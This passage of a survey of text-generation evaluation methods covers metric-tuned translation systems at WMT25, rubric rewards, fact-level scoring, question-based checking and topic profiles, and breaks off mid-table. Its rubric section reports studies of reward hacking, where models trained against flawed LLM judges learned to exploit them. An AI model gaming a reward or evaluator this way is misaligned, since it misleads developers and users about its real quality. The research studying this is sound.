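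Using a metric to select training data seems to do less damage than using it to select the final output. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English-to-Chinese examples that COMETKiwi had scored highly. This improved every metric they reported compared with training on random examples, and chrF rose from 24.4 to 26.6. When they instead used COMET to choose among 20 translations from another model, COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4 but chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

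Pombal and colleagues found the same pattern with an LLM judge, Prometheus 2. When it chose the translations, its scores for them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET and chrF scores fell. The researchers propose a correction that uses untuned systems to learn to predict the affected metric's scores from those of other metrics, then replaces the inflated score with the predicted one.

### Tuned systems at WMT

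Tuning also distorts comparisons between metrics, because a metric that overrates some systems will agree less with human rankings. This is probably why learned metrics did better at WMT in 2025 once Lavie and colleagues left out systems that might have been tuned. The systems they kept were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
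|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |

COMET-22 trailed chrF by 0.080 with all the systems included but by only 0.016 with the smaller set, so tuning may explain most of the gap. The figures for chrF and GPT-4.1 hardly changed, so the smaller set wasn't simply easier to rank.

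Sentinel-cand, which uses only the candidate, improved more than any other metric, so the excluded systems probably produced text that looked good on its own. This fits Kovacs and colleagues' finding that selecting translations by one metric can favour fluent but inaccurate ones.

The organisers had warned of this problem in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, which ranked systems automatically by combining learned metrics with LLM judges. They noted that developers had optimised some systems for the same metrics, and that some teams had used the ranking's LLM-judge method, GEMBA-ESA, as a training reward, so adding LLM judges couldn't fully correct the bias. Human ratings would later replace the automatic ranking, but the bias still mattered because the organisers used that ranking to choose which systems people would rate, typically 18 per language pair,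 and the automatic rank was final for the rest.

The scores for English to Egyptian Arabic show how much a system's ranking could depend on the choice of metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, ranked first and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked eighth. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored higher on all three learned metrics, but Gemini received higher scores from both LLM judges (84.5 to 75.0 from GPT-4.1). Tuning to learned metrics would produce this pattern, although the scores alone can't show that it happened.

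### Rewards made of several criteria

A reward based on many separate checks might be harder to exploit than a single score. Developers have tried this with rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. During training, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, an LLM judge checks each one against the rubric, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

This procedure still needs one number per answer. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the default is to add or average the scores for the criteria, often with weights:

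reward = Σᵢ wᵢ × sᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight.

Rubric rewards can work well. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with rewards based either on rubrics or on a judge's direct rating from 1 to 10. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than direct rating on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

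The HealthBench result is weak evidence for adding up separate criteria, because the best-performing method had the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall mark. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain may come from tuning to that judge. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions have fixed correct answers.

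In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a flaw to a judge to test its effects. Ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When they added a bonus for answers that praised themselves, the score fell to 36.1. In two of their eight combinations of dataset and bonus, the model never learned to exploit the flaw.

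Judges also have unintended flaws. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models check its decisions. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

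In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a weak judge harder to exploit by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step. In science, a stronger judge's score for a model trained on all the criteria peaked and then fell by 21.5 points. Ignoring about half the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points.

A more accurate judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three strong models compare the medical model trained using GPT-OSS-120B to the original. With the rubric, the three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only 9% for avoiding faults.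 Such a rubric, like ROUGE recall, barely penalizes padding.

Adding up the scores for each criterion also lets minor details make up for a serious omission. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising a patient to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten lesser pieces of advice. An answer that omits the ambulance but includes nine lesser pieces of advice gets 9 out of 15, while one that includes the ambulance and three lesser pieces gets 8.

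*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised its score on HealthBench's case-specific medical criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which checked whether the answer got the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers also measured how edits to an answer changed its reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

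Cutting the answers by 42% didn't change the second score, so length wasn't the main cause. When the researchers instead put the same criteria into groups and gave credit only if an answer met everything in a group, the model recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, so checking each criterion separately protected the model no better than giving one overall mark. The researchers' full method, which also rewrites the groups and adds conditions that cancel their credit, reached 36.8, far below the original model's 54.1. The damage also depended on the task. In writing and dialogue, two judges that saw no rubric preferred the model trained on the plain sum over the original model.

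Other researchers have proposed different ways to stop minor points from outweighing major ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, however many others it meets. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on one group of criteria at a time, partly because averaging all the groups shrinks the differences in score between answers, and the model is supposed to learn from those differences.

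## Counting which facts survive

Researchers can build a checklist from the texts themselves instead of writing a rubric. They split a source, reference or candidate into content units and check each one. The result is still a number, but a reader can trace it to the facts that the candidate kept, lost or got wrong.

The Acme reference splits into four units: the court fined Acme, the fine was 5 million euros, it was imposed on Monday, and the offence was selling unsafe toys. Candidate A gives the amount as 9 million, C leaves out the amount, and D leaves out "on Monday" and "unsafe".

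| Unit | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | correct | correct | correct |
| Amount | wrong | missing | correct |
| Date | correct | correct | missing |
| Reason | correct | correct | incomplete |
| Recall | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Precision | 3/4 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

Recall is the share of the reference's units that the candidate states correctly, and precision is the share of the candidate's units that are true. C and D had the same ROUGE-1 score, but checking each unit shows what each candidate lacks. A and C have the same recall, so only precision distinguishes the wrong amount from the missing one. D's "for selling toys" is true, so it counts towards precision, but it doesn't count towards recall because it gives only part of the reason. A more lenient evaluator could accept it, which would raise D's recall to 3/4.

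### The Pyramid Method

Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the Pyramid Method for evaluating summaries in 2004, the same year as ROUGE. Several people first write reference summaries of the same documents. Annotators then mark the phrases in these references that express the same content, even if the wording differs. Each group of matching phrases is one content unit, weighted by the number of references that contain it. Usually only a few units appear in every reference and many appear in just one, so a diagram of the units by weight looks like a pyramid.

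To score a candidate, annotators find the units that it expresses and add up their weights. Content that appears in none of the references counts as a unit with a weight of zero. Then

pyramid score = total weight of the candidate's units / highest possible total for the same number of units

Suppose four people summarise the Acme story. All four give the fine and the reason, three give the amount, and one gives the date. Candidate C's units weigh 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and the three heaviest units weigh 11, so C scores 9/11, or 0.82. A's units also weigh 9, but its false amount counts as a fourth unit, and the best total for four units is 12, so A scores 0.75. D has the three heaviest units and scores 1 if the annotators accept "for selling toys" as the reason. Otherwise it scores 7/11, or 0.64, and drops from first place to last.

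A later version of the method divides every candidate's total by the same number, the highest total possible for a summary with as many units as the average reference. The four references in this example average three units, so A and C would tie at 0.82. This version measures recall, so false additions do not lower the score.

The weights reflect what several writers thought mattered, which is more defensible than counting every word equally. But they require several carefully annotated references for every text. Atomic content units, a simpler scheme from 2022, come from one reference and all count equally, so the score is the share of units that the candidate contains.

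### The share of supported claims

Many generated texts have no reference. For these, *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead splits the candidate into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. It then checks each fact against a body of text that users trust, such as Wikipedia.

FActScore of a text = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

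A system's score is the average over the texts it agrees to write. Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT drafted lists of the atomic facts in each biography, annotators corrected the lists, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography.

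An unsupported fact isn't necessarily false. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, about a quarter were statements that Wikipedia didn't mention where the researchers expected it to. Another tenth were annotators' mistakes.

Annotation cost $4 per biography, so the paper also introduces an automatic version. A language model splits the text into facts, a search tool finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a second model checks whether the passages support each fact. The paper reports an error of less than 2 percentage points for this estimate, but that figure uses the best checker for each system.

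| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA with retrieved passages and a second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Both automatic checkers ranked the three systems correctly, but one overrated ChatGPT by 6.8 points and the other underrated PerplexityAI by 9.9. Someone evaluating a new system can't know in advance which checker suits it. ChatGPT was the better checker of individual facts, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, so its errors didn't cancel out in the average.

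FActScore measures only precision, so "The court fined Acme" would score 100%. Min and colleagues describe an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. In the paper's larger automatic comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, although GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT wrote 37. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of facts and the rate of refusals alongside the score.

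### Questioning both texts

A checker can also turn each unit into a question and look for the answer in the other text. QAEval takes its questions from the reference, and it came closer than ROUGE to measuring shared facts. Two other methods from 2020, FEQA and QAGS, take their questions from the candidate and look for the answers in the source, which reveals unsupported statements. QuestEval, from 2021, takes questions from both the source and the candidate and looks for the answers to each set in the other text.

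The Cross-Examination Framework also works in both directions. It first appeared in *MEDIC* (2024), as a test of clinical summaries, and Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Examination Framework*, extended it to translation and other tasks. It has three steps:

1. A language model writes ten yes-or-no questions about the source and ten about the candidate. According to the text that a question comes from, the answer must be "yes".
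2. The model answers the source's questions from the candidate alone, and the candidate's questions from the source alone. It may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".
3. A program counts the answers and calculates three scores.

Coverage = 100 − percentage of source questions with the answer "I don't know"

Conformity = 100 − percentage of source questions with the answer "no"

Consistency = 100 − percentage of candidate questions with the answer "I don't know"

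Omissions lower coverage, contradictions lower conformity, and unsupported additions lower consistency. Summaries get a fourth score, conciseness, which is the reduction in word count. With the Acme reference as the source and one question per unit, the candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | Coverage | Conformity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong amount) | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| C (no amount) | 75 | 100 | 100 |
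| D (no date, incomplete reason) | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The scores separate A's error from C's omission. A has perfect consistency even though the source contradicts its claim of a 9-million-euro fine, because only "I don't know" lowers consistency, and the answer to "Was the fine 9 million euros?" based on the source is "no". Under these formulas, a "no" to one of the candidate's questions affects none of the scores.

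An example in the paper departs from this rule. A small model translated an English article about bats into French and mistranslated "bats" as "mice". Of the ten questions about the translation, three were answered "yes" from the source, three "no" and four "I don't know". The formula gives a consistency of 60, but the paper reports 30, the share of "yes" answers. Counting only "yes" answers seems better, since it also penalises contradictions.

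A question's wording can also bias the model's answer. The model used the French translation to answer ten questions written from the English article, and it answered "yes" to nine, including one about whether researchers were studying bats. The translation was about mice, but it therefore scored 90 for coverage and 100 for conformity. The model may have accepted "bats" because everything else in the question matched, and the French for bats, *chauves-souris*, contains the word for mice. The questions written from the translation did expose the error, which is a good reason to write questions from both texts.

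#### How Raha and colleagues tested it

To choose a model for the job, Raha and colleagues had five open models write questions and answer one another's. They preferred a model if the others agreed on the answers to its questions and its own answers rarely differed from the majority's. DeepSeek-V3 did best overall. On Japanese translations, for example, other models' answers to its questions differed from its own only 1.75% of the time. This agreement is some evidence that the answers are right, but all five models could share the same mistake.

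They also tested the rule that every answer must be "yes". When they asked for a mixture of answers instead, the model was bad at writing questions that its text couldn't answer. Only 22.3% of the questions meant to have the answer "I don't know" got that answer when the model consulted the same text again. Under the all-"yes" rule, 99.4% of the questions got the intended answer.

Ten questions per text proved reasonable. Over ten runs on human translations into Japanese, the variance of the consistency score was 46.4 with three questions, 9.8 with ten and 9.2 with twenty. But ten questions are still a small sample of a long article. Dropping a sentence from a translation doesn't lower the score if no question covers that sentence, and each failed question lowers it by ten points.

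The three scores sometimes contradicted other metrics. In English-to-Japanese translation, the translation model NLLB-3.3B scored 72.7 on COMET and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 84.6, but on coverage NLLB scored 95.9 and Qwen 81.9. Raha and colleagues present NLLB's high scores as a sign that their framework detects meaning that wording-based metrics miss. But COMET does more than compare wording, and nobody rated these translations by hand, so either COMET or the framework could be wrong.

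They did have human annotations for English-to-Japanese translations from WMT in 2025. Professional annotators had marked 3,168 errors, of which 852 affected the meaning. The framework had a corresponding question with a mismatched answer for 78.4% of these 852 errors, but for only 23.3% of the others, such as errors of grammar and style. This suggests that the framework finds errors of meaning. However, DeepSeek-V3 ran the cross-examination and then decided which errors affected the meaning and which questions corresponded to them. The study doesn't report false alarms, where answers mismatched but the translation was fine.

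FRANK, a collection of summaries in which people had already classified the factual errors, gives more independent categories. The framework caught 92% of errors about how people or things were related and 86% of errors about names and other entities, but only 34% of errors about what a pronoun or similar phrase referred to. The choice of DeepSeek-V3 was based on the models' agreement with one another, which depends on the language. The five models' questions produced disagreement an average of 19.2% of the time for Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, and about 2.5% of the time for Japanese.

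### Precision and recall in legal answers

A lawyer needs to do more research when an answer is incomplete and to check its claims when it is unsupported. *DeCE* (Decomposed Criteria-Based Evaluation) scores these two faults separately. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (*Beyond Pointwise Scores*, 2025) developed it at Thomson Reuters, where attorneys had written reference answers to 224 questions about US law. Each reference answer separates required information, such as the governing statute, from helpful information, such as supporting cases.

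To measure recall, a language model lists the required information as criteria and checks whether the candidate meets each one. To measure precision, it splits the candidate into elements, such as legal principles and citations, and checks whether the full reference supports each one.

recall = criteria that the candidate meets / all criteria

precision = elements that the reference supports / all elements in the candidate

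In the paper's illustration, an answer about malpractice suits in Minnesota meets three of four criteria, for a recall of 0.75, and the reference supports four of its six elements, for a precision of 0.67. When they needed one number, Yu and colleagues used F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The Minnesota answer's F2 is 0.73.

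Five models answered the questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the automatic evaluation. Four experienced legal experts scored precision and recall for 100 answers, twenty from each model. They also gave each of GPT-4o's answers to the full set of questions an overall grade from 0 to 4. The paper's main result is that DeCE's F2 correlated with the experts' F2 at 0.78, while a single overall grade from the same language model correlated at 0.35. The correlations with the experts' overall grades, given in an appendix, lead to a different conclusion.

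| Automatic score | Correlation with experts' F2 | Correlation with experts' overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| DeCE F2 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| One LLM grade | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | 0.34 |

DeCE was better at predicting the experts' precision and recall, and the single grade was better at predicting their single grade, so each method did best when the experts had graded the way it did. The two columns come from different sets of answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable across a row. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can automate a lawyer's point-by-point review, but not that such a review captures a lawyer's overall opinion better than one grade does. *Thomson* (2026), a later report on the company's language models, repeats the 0.78 figure when explaining its heavy use of models as judges.

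DeCE's advantage over other methods that separate precision from recall was in recall. GPTScore, which prompts a language model for each quality without a checklist, matched DeCE's correlation of 0.69 with the experts' precision scores. For recall, the correlations were 0.80 for DeCE and 0.56 for GPTScore. A checklist from an attorney's answer therefore seems to help most with finding omissions. The experts accepted 87% of the 979 automatically written criteria unchanged, revised 12%, rejected seven and added twenty.

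The language model gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the best overall grades of the five models, rating 71% of its answers "excellent". On the separate scores, Gemini's median recall was close to 1, but its median precision was only about 0.42. A Llama model that Yu and colleagues had trained on legal texts had a higher median precision, about 0.50, but lower recall, and just 17% of its answers were rated "excellent".

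Legal questions often have several valid authorities, and a correct element still counts against precision if the reference doesn't mention it. Gemini's score therefore doesn't mean that more than half of what it wrote was wrong. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding good authorities to the references as they turn up. Until that happens, a thorough answer can have low precision because it covers more than the attorney's reference.

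### How finely to split

Each of these scores is a share of the total number of units, which depends on who or what split the text. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) applied three splitting methods to the same 200 long answers from GPT-4. One produced 5,198 units, another 10,686, and their own 15,216 before they removed duplicates.

The sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" shows why splitting text into facts is difficult. If it stays whole, a wrong year makes the entire unit false, and a correct population figure gets no credit. Separating the population from the year leaves "France has a population of 64.5 million", which nobody can check without knowing the year. TriQua keeps the main statement and attaches the year and the exclusion to it as qualifiers. The checking model receives all three together, but each counts as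 a separate unit in the score, so a wrong year loses one point out of three.

When a large Qwen model did both the splitting and the checking on 157 of the FActScore biographies, TriQua's scores had a correlation of 0.893 with the human scores and an average error of 8.2 percentage points. A method that keeps whole statements had a correlation of 0.878 and an error of 9.0 points, and one that uses bare subject-relation-object triples had a correlation of 0.892 and an error of 8.5 points. The differences are small, so the size of the units matters little for ranking biographies. The human scores also came from counting atomic facts, which probably favours methods that split finely.

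Biographies are easy to split because most of their sentences list facts about one person. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 units from encyclopaedic answers by hand and found that only one misrepresented the text. Another 13 made no sense on their own, for instance because they contained an unexplained "he" or "it". Medical advice can be much harder to split. In *MedScore* (2025), annotators judged 81.3% of the units that FActScore's splitter produced from medical answers to be invalid. They examined only three answers, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a rate that high suggests that a splitter designed for biographies doesn't suit advice.

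Restoring the missing context makes the units overlap. If every unit about Acme's fine has to mention the court, the company and the date, an error in any of these can count several times. *DnDScore* (2024) found that units with added context repeated one another more, but removing duplicates made little difference to FActScore, which changed by less than two points in every set-up except one, where it fell by almost four.

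Researchers can check the splitting itself. *DecMetrics* (2025), for example, estimates the probability that the units together still imply the original claim. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that even a split that preserves truth may change what a reader infers. For example, every unit in Candidate D is true, because Acme sold toys and the court fined it for doing so, but a reader would wonder why selling toys is an offence.

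### Trivial facts and important ones

Three of Candidate A's four units are correct. Adding that Acme is a company, that Acme exists, that courts can impose fines and that toys are products would raise its precision from 75% to 88%, even though the amount would still be wrong.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained small models to write biographies full of obvious statements or to repeat the same easy fact in different words. They scored the results with FActScore, before and after filtering the individual claims.

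| Biographies | FActScore | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat easy facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2 was five years old at the time and contained very little information about the people it described, but its text scored 28 points higher than Mistral's normal output.

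The filter, CORE, starts from a list of statements that would be true of anyone, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes". A model estimates how likely each unit is to be true given that list, and less likely units get more weight:

weight = −log P(unit | obvious statements)

The program then selects the units with the highest total weight, provided that none implies another, and checks only those. Jiang and colleagues judged the filter by whether the tricks stopped working, and had no human scores to compare with the filtered ones. The filter also measures how surprising a fact is rather than how much it matters. For example, the day of the week on which the court fined Acme is hard to guess, but few readers need to know it.

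FActScore's formula gives every fact the same weight. The Pyramid Method weights each fact by how many reference writers included it, and DeCE separates required criteria from helpful ones but counts all the required ones equally. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), which also splits legal answers into small assertions, adds a separate label for critical omissions so that users can give them more weight. In *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026), the evaluator weights each point of a reference answer by importance. All of these alternatives to equal weighting again set how much one fault counts relative to another, but readers can inspect and change the weights.

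The need for weights is clearest for summaries, which are supposed to leave things out. When Raha and colleagues applied their framework to news summaries, every system scored above 98.6 for consistency, while coverage ranged from 42 to 59. The systems invented almost nothing, but the coverage score doesn't show whether the facts they left out were the less important ones.

### Whether splitting makes checking more accurate

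Splitting shows where an error is, but it doesn't always help a model decide whether there is one. Liu and colleagues tested this with two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on short claims that came with evidence. The figures are F1 scores.

| Method | 397-billion-parameter model | 122-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim checked whole | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| Whole statements with their modifiers | 83.6 | 82.5 |
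| Triples | 81.1 | 81.5 |

Checking the whole claim worked best with both models. Methods that split the claim into units rejected too many true claims, because a claim failed if any one of its units did. Suppose a checker correctly accepts 97% of true units and its errors are independent. A true claim with five units then passes only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). These errors affect a long text's score less, because each wrongly rejected unit lowers the total only slightly.

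*CREDENCE* (2026) reports the opposite result. Splitting claims raised accuracy on all five of its test sets, by 0.2 percentage points on simple claims and by 25.8 on complex scientific ones. The checker may explain the difference. It is an 8-billion-parameter model, which probably has trouble checking several assertions at once, while a model fifty times larger may not. The paper also describes two rules for combining the verdicts, a majority vote in one place and rejection after a single failure in another, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret.

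The evidence the checker receives also matters. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims raised F1 by about 6 points on a set of rumours when each unit came with its own evidence. When every unit came with the same evidence for the whole claim, the gain almost vanished, and on another set of claims F1 fell by nearly 7 points. Better splitting can recover some of the loss. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split claims, which improved F1 by up to 7.5 points over models that had only received instructions.

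Checking individual facts costs more than asking for a single grade. With GPT-5 mini, the Cross-Examination Framework cost about half a cent per translation, roughly six times as much as GEMBA, which reads the two texts once. About two-thirds of the money went on writing the questions. Most of the rest went on resending the full text with each of the twenty questions, so answering them all in one request would save less than a third. Yu and colleagues estimate that an expert needs about 45 minutes to review one legal answer, so even a few cents would be little by comparison. For millions of routine translations, the difference is large enough that a developer might reserve the detailed check for a sample, or for texts that a cheaper metric has flagged.

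## Profiles by topic and type of content

Several methods sort content into groups and score each group. The groups may be topics that software finds in the source, the standard parts of a scientific abstract, or types of detail such as names, dates and sums of money. A list of missing facts helps an editor repair one summary, but a developer comparing two systems over a thousand summaries can use group scores to see which kinds of fact each system tends to leave out.

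### Topics found in the source

Schaper, Lohse and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Interpretable Summary Evaluation via Allocation of Contextual Embeddings*, introduced a method called MISEM. It compares a summary with what they call the reference text, by which they mean the source articles and not a human-written summary. The method has six steps:

1. A language model turns each source sentence and each token of the candidate into an embedding.
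2. A clustering program groups source sentences with similar embeddings. Each group is a topic, and the average of its embeddings is the topic's centre.
3. Each topic gets a weight, w, equal to its share of the source's sentences.
4. The program calculates the cosine between every candidate token and every topic's centre, then converts each token's cosines into shares that add up to 1.
5. It adds up each topic's shares over all the tokens and converts these totals into topic scores, s, which also add up to 1.
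6. The overall score is m = Σₜ wₜ × sₜ.

Both conversions use the softmax function, which replaces each value x with eˣ and divides by the total. Schaper and colleagues also built a tool that displays the source and the summary side by side. The user picks a topic, and the tool highlights the summary words closest to it. If the source of the Acme story had several paragraphs about defects in the toys and the tool highlighted nothing in the summary for that topic, the user would easily see that the summary had left the defects out.

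The overall score had a Pearson correlation with the Pyramid score of 0.404 on the TAC 2008 summaries and 0.349 on TAC 2009. The 2008 figure is slightly inflated because Schaper and colleagues chose their settings by trying combinations on the same data. Two earlier methods that also need no human summary did better. PacSum reached about 0.50 in both years, and the best version of SUPERT reached 0.466 in 2008 and 0.436 in 2009. Neither gives a score per topic, so a user might accept the weaker correlation to get the profile. But Schaper and colleagues tested only the overall score and did not check whether people agree with the topic scores, which are the reason for using the method.

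The algorithm as printed gives some reason to doubt those scores. They add up to 1, so they show the relative weight of each topic in a summary, not how much the summary says about it. A summary that covers every topic thoroughly can therefore have the same profile as one that barely touches each of them. The second softmax also exaggerates small differences. If each of 100 tokens is split 51% to 49% between two topics, the totals are 51 and 49, but the topic scores are 0.88 and 0.12.

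The total can also favor a summary that covers fewer topics. If three topics have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a summary whose topic scores match those weights gets 0.46, while one that deals only with the largest topic gets 0.60. This is odd given MISEM's assumption that topical diversity is "vital for high-quality summaries". Its designers acknowledge that MISEM, like other embedding-based metrics, can give a good score to a summary that contradicts the source.

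MISEM seems to have had no direct successors, although others have pursued the same idea. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that maps the source documents, placing similar ones close together and each summary sentence near the documents that support it. In the paper's example, the summary sentences gather around documents on global infrastructure, and none are near a cluster about dark matter and scramjets. In a user study, both this map and a second layout, which arranges documents by the summary sentences they support, improved accuracy and reduced workload compared with a plain list. The second layout did best overall, but only the map shows neglected topics as regions.

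### The parts of a scientific abstract

Topics found by clustering differ from one source to the next, so evaluators can't average per-topic scores over a test set, as they can with fixed categories. *Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the four usual facets of a scientific abstract: background, method, result and conclusion. A language model extracts the passage for each facet from the reference (the published abstract) and from the candidate. It then rates how well the two passages match, from 1 to 3 for background and conclusion and from 1 to 4 for method and result.

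One example concerns a study of zinc and vitamin D. The candidate's background was sound and scored 3 out of 3. Its result mentioned a correlation between the two substances but not whether it was positive or negative, and scored 3 out of 4. Its conclusion linked low zinc to too much vitamin D, when the study had found too little, and scored 1 out of 3.

When they needed a total, Chen and colleagues used weights that they had fitted to one annotator's overall marks:

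total = 0.1 × background/3 + 0.3 × method/4 + 0.3 × result/4 + 0.3 × conclusion/3

(The printed formula also divides by four, but that would make the reported totals, which go up to 0.88, impossible.) If the vitamin D abstract had full marks for its method, its total would be 0.725, which looks respectable even though the text gets its conclusion backwards. The four separate marks show that there is a fault but not what kind, because the rules give a 1 both to a passage that contradicts the reference and to one with no relevant content.

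To test the method, Chen and colleagues had two annotators with doctorates rate 500 machine-written abstracts, five for each of 100 papers. The facet scores from language models correlated with the human scores at up to 0.69, while ROUGE-L, BERTScore and other existing metrics stayed below 0.4. GPT-4 did much worse when it rated the match between two abstracts from 1 to 4. That comparison favours the facets, because the simple prompt had no detailed rules and the annotators had used the facet rules. DeCE had the same advantage when lawyers scored answers point by point.

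The profiles showed patterns that a total would hide. GPT-3.5 wrote long backgrounds and left out many of the numbers, which matter a lot in a scientific abstract. The ranking also depended on the metric. On biomedical papers, ROUGE-L ranked LongT5, a model trained to summarise, first of six systems and Llama 2 fourth, while the annotators ranked Llama 2 first and LongT5 second.

Facets are now also used to write abstracts, not just to judge them. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) sorts a biomedical paper's paragraphs into six groups similar to these facets, summarises each group separately and merges the results. For evaluation, *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) replaces the parts of an abstract with the parts of an argument, which in a court opinion are the legal issue, the judge's reasons and the conclusion. It splits each part into atomic facts, and a language model labels each fact as covered,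 missing or wrong. These labels remove the ambiguity in the facet marks.

Legal opinions are a hard test because the argument is thinly spread through the text. In the Canadian cases that Elaraby and Litman used, the argument made up about 8% of the opinions but 67% of the human-written summaries. They tested eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the summaries left out 28% to 56% of the important facts and got fewer than 6% wrong. The models kept conclusions more often than issues and reasons, so a reader would often learn who won but not why. Larger models mostly left out less, and today's best systems may do considerably better.

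On 87 summaries that legal experts had rated for coverage, the method's overall score had a Pearson correlation of 0.593 with their ratings, compared with 0.539 for ROUGE-1. With so few summaries, that difference could be due to chance. The stronger argument for the method is that ROUGE can't distinguish a missing reason from a missing conclusion.

Any fixed set of categories can leave out some kinds of content. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examined 4,900 summaries from ten language models for one such kind, the details that limit how widely a finding applies. In a direct comparison with summaries by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing an overly broad claim, and newer models tended to do worse. The facet rules put limitations under "conclusion", where a summary that omits them could still be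 rated generally consistent with the reference and get full marks.

### The Coverage Ratio

A 2026 forum post proposed a measure for types of detail: people, locations, money, dates, numbers and negation. For each type, let X be 1 if the source contains it and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the summary preserves it and 0 if not. Then

Coverage Ratio = I(X; Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures how uncertain we are about whether a source contains the type. If a share *p* of the sources do, then

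H(X) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

H(X), the uncertainty about whether a source contains the type, is 1 bit when half of the sources contain it and 0.29 bits when 95% do. The mutual information, I(X; Y), is how much the summary reduces that uncertainty. The ratio I(X; Y)/H(X) is the share of the uncertainty that the summary removes. It is 0 when Y is unrelated to X and 1 when the summary always settles whether the source contained the type. Statisticians have long called this ratio the uncertainty coefficient.

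The post applies it to BART and DistilBART summaries of 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles. BART is a model from 2019, and DistilBART is a smaller model trained to imitate it.

| Measure | BART | DistilBART |
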